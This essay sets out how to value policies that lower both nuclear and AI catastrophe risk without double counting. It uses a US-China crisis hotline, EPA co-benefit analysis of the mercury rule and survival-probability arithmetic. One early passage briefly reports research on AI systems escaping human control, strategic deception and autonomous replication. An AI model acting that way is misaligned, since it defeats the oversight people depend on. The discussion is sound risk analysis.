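# Valuing measures that reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk without double counting

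## The counting problem when one measure lowers two risks

A dual-risk measure is a policy, project or grant whose supporters say it lowers the risks of both nuclear catastrophe and catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Better crisis communication between the United States and China is one example. A hotline between the two militaries may stop a false alarm from growing into a nuclear exchange, and a similar line may let either government warn the other about an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Governments and donors can also choose specialist measures, which target one of the two risks and are judged by their effect on it. To compare the two kinds, they have to decide how much credit the dual-risk measure deserves, and they can easily double count by crediting the same avoided loss more than once.

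Recent diplomacy has made this a practical question. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the AI channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and might make accidental escalation less likely. The channel has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. Lonergan also notes that both governments worry about AI systems influencing decisions to use nuclear weapons, where the two risks overlap. Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's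 *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* propose a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, intended to prevent a nuclear crisis.

### The two risks

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reported that the United States and Russia hold around 83% of the world's stockpile, while China has 620 warheads and the fastest-growing arsenal. The total has shrunk since the Cold War because states dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects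 that to reverse and judges that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising. None of these figures is a probability of war. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, many of them through famine if soot from burning cities dimmed the sun, though climate modellers disagree about how much cooling would follow.

AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes, including deliberate misuse, but loss of control bears most directly on human extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts find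 extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is explicitly not a probability. It also rests on systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Any percentage put on AI catastrophe is therefore a judgement, with no record of past cases to check it against.

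The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of different severity. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe may be survivable. For example, a war could kill a tenth of the world's population and still leave a civilisation able to recover. Most of the nuclear wars that planners worry about would probably be survivable, whereas much of the concern about losing control of AI is about existential catastrophe.

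*Total existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes a common shortcut for comparing existential catastrophes. It assumes that existential risks differ only in probability, not in severity, because every world that has lost its potential falls so far short of one that has fulfilled it that the differences among the ones that fall short hardly matter. On that assumption, a one-percentage-point reduction in any existential risk is worth the same. The entry lists two exceptions. A catastrophe that creates suffering on an astronomical scale would be much worse than extinction, and a technology such as AI may raise existential risk while also bringing humanity closer to its potential, a benefit left out when only risk is counted. The shortcut does not help with survivable catastrophes.

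### A $10 million programme

Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a crisis-communication programme between the United States and China. Over a fixed period, the programme cuts the probability of a nuclear catastrophe from 2% to 1.8% and the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real risks or of what such a programme could do.

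| | Without the programme | With the programme | Absolute risk reduction | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | 1% |

Absolute risk reduction is the fall in a probability in percentage points. Relative risk reduction is the same fall as a share of the starting risk. The programme cuts nuclear risk by 0.2 percentage points and AI risk by 0.1, which are relative reductions of 10% and 1%. A nuclear charity could truthfully advertise that the programme cuts the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a tenth, but that figure is misleading when comparing risks of different sizes. A 10% cut in the AI risk would be a whole percentage point, five times the reduction from a 10% cut in the nuclear risk. Relative reductions also cannot be added across risks, because they are shares of different starting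 risks. Absolute reductions are at least in the same unit, and their raw sum here is 0.3 points.

Both reductions depend on a baseline, the world expected without the measure, including everything that others are already doing. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reports that the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign their memorandum "as soon as possible". Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for an annual working group on crisis communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). An evaluator who left these efforts out of the baseline would credit the donor with progress that the two governments were making anyway. If official talks alone would have lowered the nuclear risk from 2% to 1.9%, the programme would have contributed only 0.1 percentage points of the reduction,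 not 0.2. In the example, the starting figures of 2% and 10% already allow for such efforts.

A baseline is used to value a measure, while counterfactual impact is used to value the contribution of a person or organisation behind it. An actor's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with their contribution minus its value without it, and this can differ greatly from the value of the measure. If a second donor stood ready to pay the whole $10 million, the programme would still lower both risks, but the first donor's counterfactual impact would be only the value of whatever the second donor funded instead.

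In the analysis of regulation, a co-benefit is a good effect of a measure outside its stated purpose, and a co-cost is a bad one. In its guidelines for preparing economic analyses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) lists other names for such effects, including "ancillary" and "indirect" benefits and, for harmful effects, "countervailing risks". Which effect counts as the co-benefit depends on the funder's purpose. For a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, it is the 0.1-point fall in AI risk, while for a funder of AI safety it is the 0.2-point fall in nuclear risk, which is twice as large as the intended effect.

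The nuclear foundation might credit the programme with cutting risk by 0.2 points and the AI funder with 0.1, for a sum of 0.3. Someone who cares only whether humanity avoids both catastrophes will instead want the change in the chance that neither happens, which is slightly less than the sum if the two risks are independent. The choice of figure can decide where money goes. The programme costs $10 million, which is about $33 million per point of risk removed if it is credited with 0.3 points, $50 million at 0.2 points and $100 million at 0.1. Another hypothetical measure, specialised in nuclear risk, also costs $10 million and cuts that risk by 0.25 points, or $40 million per point. The programme is more cost-effective than this measure if both its effects count in full, but not if only its nuclear effect counts.

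### Four ways of counting twice, and one of counting too little

If a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would each destroy humanity's long-term future, a programme that prevents both still saves only one future. An evaluator double counts by crediting the programme with saving that future from nuclear war and again from AI in scenarios where both would have happened. In those scenarios, preventing the nuclear war alone saves nothing in the long run, because the AI catastrophe still follows. The chance of both happening is small while both risks are small and grows as they do. Double counting is less of a problem for survivable catastrophes, because two in the same century can each do separate damage, and a measure that prevents both then prevents two losses.

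**The same benefit from two measures.** The hotline may prevent some of the same wars as a rule requiring human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's statement in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in such decisions. Suppose a faulty warning would lead to war only if nobody telephoned and no human checked the machine's advice. Analysts of the hotline and analysts of the human-involvement rule could then each credit their own measure with averting the same war, and both studies may be sound when read alone. If each measure by itself would cut nuclear risk by 0.2 points, the pair might cut it by 0.3, but a government that added the two estimates together would expect 0.4.

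Two foundations each pay $5 million towards the programme, and each tells its board that it lowered nuclear risk by 0.2 points. Both reports can be true. If the programme needed all $10 million to go ahead, it would have failed had either foundation withheld its grant, so each foundation's counterfactual impact is the full 0.2 points, leaving aside what else the money could have done. The error is to add the two reports together, which gives a reduction of 0.4 points when the risk fell by only 0.2. One remedy is to divide the result between the foundations, for instance by the Shapley value, which credits each participant with the average value it adds over all the orders in which the participants could have joined.

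An analyst can count one causal path twice when a measure works by reducing a risk factor, which is a condition, such as war between great powers, that raises the probability of several catastrophes. If the hotline lowers nuclear risk by preventing war between the United States and China, an analyst who records a 0.2-point fall in nuclear risk and then adds a further sum for the lower chance of that war has counted the same benefit twice. Proposals such as the AI-incident hotline described by The Jerusalem Post are especially prone to double counting, because a nuclear war that began with an AI system's mistake could go in either the nuclear or the AI column of the table, though it should be entered in only one. Reducing a risk factor can have other effects that deserve an entry, for example if the absence of war also made it easier to agree on AI safety rules, but the analyst has to separate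 those from the path already counted.

Guarding against these mistakes can lead to the opposite one, leaving out a real benefit. A nuclear foundation does this if it rejects the $10 million programme in favour of the specialist measure worth 0.25 points because it ignored the programme's 0.1-point reduction in AI risk as outside its remit. That reduction matters just as much to the people it protects, whatever the foundation's remit. The US Office of Management and Budget took a similar line in its 2023 draft guidance on regulatory analysis, which held that "ancillary" effects do not differ from "primary" ones in any way that matters to the analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the two do differ and that the office was passing off a change of substance as a change of wording. An agency or charity may well have good reason not to act on a benefit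 outside its remit, since legislators and donors gave it money for a particular purpose.

The main ways of valuing a dual-risk measure differ over which of these errors is most important to avoid. Cost-benefit analysts count every effect of a measure, whatever its purpose. People whose overriding concern is humanity's survival count only the change in total survival probability. Analysts can also score whole sets of measures together to account for overlaps, or look for measures that do well under several worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions that each produce their own ranking. The Shapley value is used to divide the credit once the total is known. Sceptics doubt that a measure chosen for its effect on one risk is likely to be among the best for the other. Much of the disagreement is about whether the losses from a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe should be measured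 on one scale, and how far the two risks share causes. Health policy and philanthropy have faced versions of the same problem with real budgets, and their records offer some evidence about which counting methods work.

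## The case for counting every benefit, and the US mercury rule

Welfare economists judge a policy by how much better or worse off it leaves everyone it affects, whatever its purpose. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which the US Congress set in 1974 to save fuel. Fewer people died on the roads as a result. Someone who survived because traffic had slowed gained as much as if Congress had passed the law to prevent crashes. Cost-benefit analysts therefore put a money value on every effect they can, add up the benefits and subtract the costs. They count each co-benefit once and in full, and subtract each co-cost in the same way.

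US presidents have required federal agencies to analyse their major regulations in this way since 1981. Rules on air pollution show how much co-benefits can matter, because equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others. In 1990 Congress set up a trading programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants, mainly to protect forests and lakes from acid rain. Sulphur dioxide also helps form fine particles, which are less than 2.5 microns across and contribute to early deaths. Most of the programme's measured benefits came from people breathing in fewer of these particles, a result few had expected when the programme began.

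### How often co-benefits decide the result

Aldy and colleagues collected the EPA's analyses of the 58 major rules it issued from 1997 to 2019 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. A major rule has an economic impact of at least $100 million in some year. The EPA put a dollar value on at least some of the benefits of 48 of these rules. On average, co-benefits made up about 46% of that value. The share ranged from 0% for some rules aimed at fine particles to 100% for several rules aimed at toxic pollutants. Reductions in fine particles accounted for 96% of the total value of co-benefits.

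Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) found in *Cobenefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the published version of the study, that co-benefits decided the result in nearly half of cases, compared with exactly half in the working paper. Even "nearly half" may be a little high. In the working paper, 24 of the 48 rules would have had costs above their measured benefits if the EPA had left out co-benefits, but five rules failed the cost-benefit test even with co-benefits included. Unless those five failed because of co-costs, they must be among the 24, which leaves about 19 rules, or 40%, that passed because of their co-benefits.

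The researchers had to judge which benefits were co-benefits. For example, a 1998 rule limited nitrogen oxides to reduce ozone, but it also reduced fine particles. They treated ozone as the target and counted the particle benefits as co-benefits. In three vehicle rules issued jointly by the EPA and the transport department, about $130 billion of fuel savings would be reclassified if an analyst considered only the EPA's legal authority. The classification doesn't matter to a welfare economist, because the total stays the same. But if agencies excluded co-benefits, a rule's apparent worth would depend on how someone had interpreted the statute behind it.

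A benefit can also make up a large share of measured benefits without making up a large share of actual benefits. Economists have well-established methods for valuing the health effects of fine particles, but much weaker ones for mercury. Once an agency has shown that benefits exceed costs, it has little reason to spend more money measuring the rest. This is probably part of the reason 79% of the rules on toxic pollutants had targeted benefits below their costs.

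### Going after the second pollutant directly

If the co-benefits of a rule are so large, critics ask, why not regulate the second pollutant directly? Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in 2012 that the EPA could reduce fine particles more cheaply by confronting them than by using its authority over toxic pollutants. Aldy and colleagues built a simple model to test the argument. It has two pollutants, which can stand for mercury and fine particles, and two kinds of control. Let *x* be the effort that power plants put into mercury controls and *y* the effort they put into particle controls, each measured in units of its own pollutant removed. Then:

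- mercury removed = *x* + γ₂*y*
- particles removed = *y* + γ₁*x*

The two γs are spillovers between 0 and 1. If γ₁ is 0.5, every unit of mercury control also removes half a unit of particles. Each further unit of control costs more than the last, and plants comply with any rule as cheaply as they can.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let both spillovers be 0.5 and let the total cost be *x*² + *y*².

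| Rules in force | Mercury removed | Particles removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury rule requiring 10 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Particle rule requiring 8 | 6.4 | 8 | 51.2 |
| Particle rule requiring 8, plus mercury rule requiring 10 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Particle rule requiring 8, plus mercury rule requiring 12 | 12 | 9.6 | 115.2 |

With only the mercury rule in force, plants remove 10 units of mercury and, as a co-benefit, 8 units of particles, at a cost of 80. A rule that targeted particles directly could remove the same 8 units for 51.2. Dudley is therefore right that the direct route is cheaper, but it also removes 3.6 fewer units of mercury. The saving of 28.8 justifies that loss only if removing a unit of mercury is worth less than 8. Leaving the lost mercury reductions out of the comparison means ignoring a co-benefit of the particle rule. Aldy and colleagues conclude that the efficiency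 argument against counting co-benefits generally works only for people who have already decided to ignore them.

The argument also depends on the regulator actually regulating particles directly. In May 2020 the EPA withdrew the legal finding behind its mercury rule, after excluding the rule's particle benefits. Weeks earlier it had proposed not to tighten its standard for fine particles in outdoor air, and later that year it kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, according to *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026), from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). The Biden administration lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. The EPA under Donald Trump then asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit, and the court refused on 26 June 2026, according to King's *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (2026). An agency that resists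 a tighter limit on particles cannot very well justify excluding particle benefits from a mercury rule on the grounds that regulating particles directly is cheaper.

### When another rule already covers the second pollutant

Critics also say that the EPA counts reductions it has already required elsewhere. In 2015 the lawyer C. Boyden Gray argued that the agency double counted whenever it credited another rule with reducing fine particles or ozone, because existing rules already required those reductions. In the model this is sometimes true. Suppose the particle rule requiring 8 units is in place before the mercury rule arrives. Plants already remove 6.4 units of mercury as a side effect, so a new mercury rule requiring 6 would change nothing and deserves no credit. A mercury rule requiring 10 makes plants shift towards mercury controls, but they still remove only 8 units of particles, so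 the rule no longer has the co-benefit of 8 units that it had when it stood alone.

A stricter mercury rule can still have a co-benefit. If it requires 12 units, plants remove 9.6 units of particles, 1.6 more than the particle rule requires. An analyst who measured from a baseline without any rules would credit the mercury rule with all 9.6 units and count 8 of them twice. Following Gray and crediting it with nothing would leave out the extra 1.6 units. Aldy and colleagues treat both as mistakes, and measuring from a baseline that includes the existing particle rule avoids both.

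Emissions caps illustrate the problem. Suppose the law limits all power plants together to 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and lets them trade permits. A mercury rule leads some plants to install equipment that also removes 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Those plants sell the permits they no longer need, and the buyers emit 10 tonnes more. The buyers save some money, which is a benefit, but total emissions are still 100 tonnes and the air is no cleaner on average. Economists call this regulatory rebound. It can eliminate the whole co-benefit while the cap is binding, meaning that plants would emit more if the law allowed it. If the plants were already well below 100 tonnes, spare permits would be worth almost nothing and the 10-tonne reduction would be real.

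*Increasing Consistency and Transparency in Considering Benefits and Costs*, a comment on the EPA's cost-benefit procedures by the free-market think tank R Street, accepts that a proper baseline deals with some claims of double counting but calls rebound "the more problematic mechanism". That seems fair, because an analyst can look up which rules are in force but has to predict how hundreds of plants will respond to a new rule to estimate rebound.

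Limits on particles in outdoor air raise a similar difficulty because they apply to whole areas. If a city would otherwise exceed the limit, officials would have to reduce particle pollution anyway, so a mercury rule may only change which factory makes the reductions. Where the air already meets the limit, the reductions are additional, and their value depends on how much harm particles do at low concentrations.

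### The mercury rule, from 2012 to the repeal

Mercury from coal-fired power plants ends up in water, builds up in fish and can damage the brains of young children. In February 2012 the EPA finalised the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limited mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired plants. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the measurable benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants themselves would be only $4 million to $6 million. Once it added the other benefits, nearly all from fewer fine particles, the total was $37 billion to $90 billion.

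Opponents could therefore say the rule cost about 2,000 times what it was worth, and its defenders could say it repaid its cost at least three times over. The mercury figure was certainly too low, since the EPA could value only a small part of the harm. According to a timeline by Harvard EELP, a 2019 draft report from the agency's own scientific advisers recommended a new assessment covering all the fish people eat, not just freshwater fish caught for recreation. But the critics' point about the direct route is stronger here than in the model. On the EPA's measured figures, a regulator who got the same particle reductions from a cheaper particle rule would have lost almost nothing by giving up the mercury reductions. The reply that this ignores mercury works only if the unmeasured harm from mercury is large.

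In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the EPA acted unreasonably in treating cost as irrelevant when it decided that regulating the plants was "appropriate and necessary", the test in the statute. The court did not decide whether co-benefits had to count. The standards stayed in force while the EPA considered their costs, and in 2016 the agency found them justified.

The first Trump administration reversed that finding in May 2020. Aldy and colleagues note that the reversal rested entirely on leaving out the particle benefits, and that the EPA was inconsistent about excluding indirect effects. In the same year, it counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion when it revised its car emissions rules. In 2019, it had argued that separate limits on methane from oil and gas sites were redundant because limits on other gases already reduced methane as a co-benefit.

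The 2020 decision left the mercury standards in place. Power companies had by then installed the equipment, and in 2019 trade groups and unions had asked the EPA not to put that investment at risk. An analyst considering a repeal in 2020 could not have counted that spending as a saving, because companies had already spent the money. The estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year was relative to a baseline without the equipment.

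In 2023 the Biden administration restored the finding, and in 2024 it tightened the standards. Plants had to meet a lower limit on particles that carry toxic metals and monitor those emissions continuously. Plants that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, had to meet the same mercury limit as other coal plants. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the EPA's figures for these amendments with those the agency used to repeal them.

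| EPA estimates for 2028–2037 | 2024 amendments | 2026 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | $790 million | $670 million saved |
| Health effects of particles and ozone | $260 million benefit | No money value |
| Climate effects | $130 million benefit | No money value |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | No money value | No money value |

Even with co-benefits counted in full, the 2024 amendments had measured benefits of $390 million against costs of $790 million. The EPA justified them by citing advances in technology and benefits it could not price, such as keeping 900 to 1,000 pounds of mercury a year out of the environment. So counting co-benefits does not always make a regulation's measured benefits exceed its costs, and the second Trump administration could have made a respectable case for repeal while counting every measured benefit.

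In January 2026, in a rule about gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that the agency's reason was that dollar figures had given the public a false sense of precision. The EPA would still estimate changes in emissions while it looked for better ways to describe the uncertainty. Critics accused the agency of valuing human life at nothing. The advisory calls this overblown, because Congress wrote most of the Clean Air Act so that the EPA sets limits without weighing costs against health benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets standards for outdoor air. Presidential orders, which courts do not enforce, require cost-benefit analyses of major rules.

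The EPA now assigns no dollar value to cleaner air even when cleaner air is the purpose of the rule, which goes further than the old dispute about co-benefits. Its worry about precision is reasonable, and the usual response is to publish a range. The original mercury analysis did so, and even its lowest estimate of the benefits was almost four times the cost. If an agency gives a dollar value for costs but not for benefits, any total it calculates treats the benefits as zero.

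The EPA finalised the repeal of the 2024 amendments in February 2026, which brought the 2012 standards back into force. It expected the repeal to add 1,531 pounds of mercury in 2035 and to raise mercury emissions by 23%. In 2025 Trump had exempted many plants from the 2024 amendments, most of them until July 2029, and the EPA included those exemptions in its baseline. The repeal therefore appears to cause little extra pollution before then, because the same administration had already allowed it. To estimate the effect of the whole policy, an analyst would have to measure the exemptions and the repeal together.

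Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue States Join Challenge to EPA Power Plant Emissions Rule* (2026) reported a second petition the next day from 21 attorneys for Democratic-led states and localities, and the court combined the two cases on 1 April. The groups also asked the EPA to reconsider, partly because it had not quantified the health effects. According to Harvard EELP, they requested a six-month pause in the case in May to give the agency time to respond, and the EPA and industry groups opposed the request. By 23 June the parties had filed no significant arguments on the merits.

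National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) calls the treatment of co-benefits the central legal issue. Courts do not enforce the presidential orders, but they can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The EPA may be vulnerable because it relied on cost to argue that the 2024 amendments were unnecessary, yet left out health benefits that it had established methods for estimating.

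The same question is likely to come up for carbon, because earlier carbon rules relied heavily on the health benefits of cleaner air. In September 2026 the EPA revoked most of the Biden-era limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and environmental and health groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*).

### Did the mercury rule and the Clean Power Plan claim the same benefits?

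One of those carbon rules was the Clean Power Plan of 2015, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The EPA expected it to bring billions of dollars a year in climate benefits and billions more from reducing fine particles and ozone. Many of the same coal plants were already subject to the mercury rule, which the EPA had justified by its particle benefits three years earlier, so it was natural to suspect that the agency had counted the same benefits twice.

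Whether it did depends on the starting point for the second calculation. Suppose a coal plant emits 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the mercury rule cuts this to 60, and the carbon rule then closes the plant. If the analyst measures the carbon rule's effect from 60 tonnes, the two rules get credit for 40 and 60 tonnes, which add up to the plant's original 100. If the analyst measures it from the original 100 instead, the carbon rule gets credit for all 100, and the two rules appear to have removed 140 tonnes from a plant that emitted only 100. The same problem arises when two public health programmes would avert the same death.

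The EPA's guidelines require analysts to assume full compliance with every enacted rule, even those not yet in effect, and its modelling for the Clean Power Plan treated the mercury rule as in force. The plan's particle benefits were therefore meant to be additional to those of the mercury rule, so the simple version of the double-counting charge fails. Critics can still dispute the size of the benefit by arguing that the EPA misjudged rebound or overestimated the harm from particles in air that was already fairly clean.

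Updating the baseline gives the right total, but the split depends on which rule came first. If the carbon rule had closed the plant before the mercury rule existed, it would have received credit for all 100 tonnes and the mercury rule for none. An enacted rule may also never take effect, as happened with the Clean Power Plan, which the Supreme Court suspended in 2016 and the EPA replaced in 2019. Keeping it in the baseline during those years would have credited it with reductions that other rules or cheap natural gas produced.

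### Applying the method to nuclear and AI risk

A welfare economist would count both the 0.2-point fall in nuclear risk and the 0.1-point fall in AI risk as benefits of the $10 million crisis-communication programme. The mercury rule suggests checking those figures before adding them up.

The baseline needs updating when circumstances change. Suppose the donor considers renewing the programme after the United States and China have opened their official channel for AI incidents. If that channel already carries every warning the programme would have carried, the AI co-benefit is now zero, even if the original estimate was sound. If the channel exists only on paper, as the Clean Power Plan did, the co-benefit may still be the full 0.1 points.

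A binding cap produces a complete rebound, but no law caps the total risk of an AI catastrophe, so a complete rebound isn't guaranteed here. There could still be a partial one. For example, commanders who trust a hotline to sort out false alarms might hand more of their early-warning work to AI systems, which would undo some of the reduction in risk. An evaluator should therefore estimate a measure's effect after people have adjusted to it.

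Analysts need to look for co-costs as carefully as they look for co-benefits, though supporters of a measure have less reason to do so. Environmental economists have found many co-costs. One limit on overfishing made air pollution from fishmeal plants worse, and the EPA expected its 2010 standards for cement plants to raise carbon dioxide emissions because the control equipment would use more electricity. In the crisis-communication programme, meetings between AI specialists might spread techniques that speed up the development of dangerous systems. If better warnings cut AI risk by 0.14 points and the spread of these techniques raised it by 0.04, the programme should get credit for a net reduction of 0.1 points.

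Dudley's question about the direct route also applies to any dual-risk measure, provided that the comparison includes both effects. The specialist nuclear measure costs $40 million per percentage point, so if the donor can buy part of it, the programme's 0.2-point reduction in nuclear risk would cost $8 million that way. The programme costs $10 million, so the donor is in effect paying the other $2 million for a 0.1-point reduction in AI risk. If a specialist AI measure could achieve that reduction for $1 million, the donor would do better to split the budget between the two specialist measures, but at $5 million the programme would be the better buy. As with the EPA in 2020, a cheaper route is a reason to reject the programme only if the donor or somebody else will actually fund that route.

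Adding the two benefits together also assumes that the value of one does not depend on the other, which Aldy and colleagues mention only in a footnote. This assumption is reasonable for air pollution, because a person who avoids lung disease still gains from a more stable climate. It is much less safe for existential catastrophes, because each would destroy the same long-term future.

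## The case for counting only the change in total survival

Humanity can lose its long-term future only once, so some people who work on existential risk judge a measure solely by how much it changes total survival probability, which is the chance that none of the catastrophes considered occurs in the period. On this view, the crisis-communication programme has a single benefit, a higher chance of avoiding both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. An evaluator has to count the damage from survivable catastrophes separately.

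### The gain from cutting both risks

Let *N* be the probability of a nuclear catastrophe and *A* the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the two are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely, humanity avoids both with probability (1 − *N*)(1 − *A*). Risks that share causes need an extra term. Now suppose a measure cuts the first risk by *n* and the second by *a*. Survival rises to (1 − *N* + *n*)(1 − *A* + *a*), and subtracting the old figure from the new one leaves:

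gain in survival = *n*(1 − *A*) + *a*(1 − *N*) + *na*

Each term covers a different set of futures. The first covers those in which the measure prevents a nuclear catastrophe and no AI catastrophe would have happened. The second covers those in which it prevents an AI catastrophe and no nuclear catastrophe would have happened. The third covers those in which both would have happened and the measure prevents both.

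The crisis-communication programme raises survival from 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, to 0.982 × 0.901, or 88.48%. The first term contributes 0.18 percentage points of the 0.278-point gain, the second 0.098 and the third 0.0002. The raw sum of 0.3 points slightly overstates the gain. The error becomes serious when both risks are large, even if the programme achieves the same relative reductions of 10% and 1%.

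| | Running example | Much higher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | 2% to 1.8% | 20% to 18% |
| AI risk | 10% to 9.9% | 50% to 49.5% |
| Survival without the programme | 88.2% | 40% |
| Survival with the programme | 88.48% | 41.41% |
| Gain in survival | 0.278 points | 1.41 points |
| Raw sum of the two reductions | 0.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Overstatement from adding | 8% | 77% |

In the high-risk version, half of the futures in which the programme averts a nuclear catastrophe end in an AI catastrophe anyway, so only one of its two points of nuclear risk reduction adds to survival. An evaluator who adds 2 and 0.5 is counting each reduction as if the other risk did not exist.

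The same mistake is possible with a measure that targets only one risk. The $10 million nuclear measure cuts nuclear risk by 0.25 points but raises survival by only 0.225 points, because a tenth of the futures it saves from war are lost to AI. It therefore costs about $44 million per point of survival, up from $40 million on the raw figures, while the crisis-communication programme costs about $36 million, up from $33 million. The programme's lead grows slightly because it also reduces AI risk, and each point off AI risk adds 0.98 points to survival, compared with 0.90 for a point off nuclear risk.

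A measure should not lose credit for working on both risks at once. The third term is positive, so the two reductions slightly reinforce each other. Suppose each risk were 50%. Removing either one alone would raise survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points, but removing both would raise it to 100%, a gain of 75. Preventing a war is worth more if humanity is then less likely to lose its future to AI. This reinforcement is the opposite of the overlap between the hotline and the rule requiring human involvement in military decisions. It is no reason to favour dual-risk measures, though, because two specialist measures that cut the risks by the same amounts would also produce it, and in the running example it is negligible.

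### Dividing a budget among several risks

The survival formula also affects where money should go. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider a decision-maker with a fixed budget to spend on several independent existential risks. Each risk has a baseline survival probability, the chance of surviving it with no further spending. Each also has an "addressability", the amount that probability would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Every dollar spent on a given risk raises its survival probability by the same amount, and the budget is too small to eliminate any risk.

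Because total survival is a product, the proportional improvement in each factor determines the gain. Raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 40% to 41% multiplies total survival by 41/40, a gain of 2.5%. Raising another from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%. The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability. Spending on that risk raises its survival probability and therefore its ratio. Once its ratio matches the next lowest, the decision-maker should fund both risks, keeping their ratios equal, and add further risks in the same way until the money runs out.

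Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one disaster and a 50% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by 20 percentage points. The best plan spends three quarters of the budget on the first disaster and a quarter on the second. This raises both chances to 55% and total survival, the chance of surviving both, to 30.25%. An even split gives 30%, and so does spending everything on the first. All three plans are far better than doing nothing, which leaves total survival at 20%, so in this case dividing the money poorly lowers total survival only slightly.

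Under this rule, the improvement that looks smaller can be worth more. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% is better than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because it brings total survival to 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

For the donor with $10 million, the risks are much smaller and so is the effect of the budget. A specialist AI measure that cuts AI risk by only about 0.23 points would match the nuclear measure that cuts nuclear risk by 0.25 points. Under the rule, this donor also shouldn't split the money between specialist measures unless they are almost exactly tied. The nuclear ratio is 98 divided by 0.25, or 392, and spending the entire budget would raise it only to 393. If returns stay constant, the risk that is the better buy at the start will almost certainly remain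 so until the money is spent.

In the model, each dollar goes to one risk, but a dual-risk measure is easy to add by summing its proportional effects. The programme raises the chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe by 0.204% of its starting value and the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe by 0.111% of its starting value. Together, these effects raise total survival by about 0.315% of its starting value of 88.2%, which is again 0.278 percentage points.

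### How people divide the money in experiments

Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule without being told it. In their first experiment, run in November 2023, they recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Each participant received six such problems from a set of 120.

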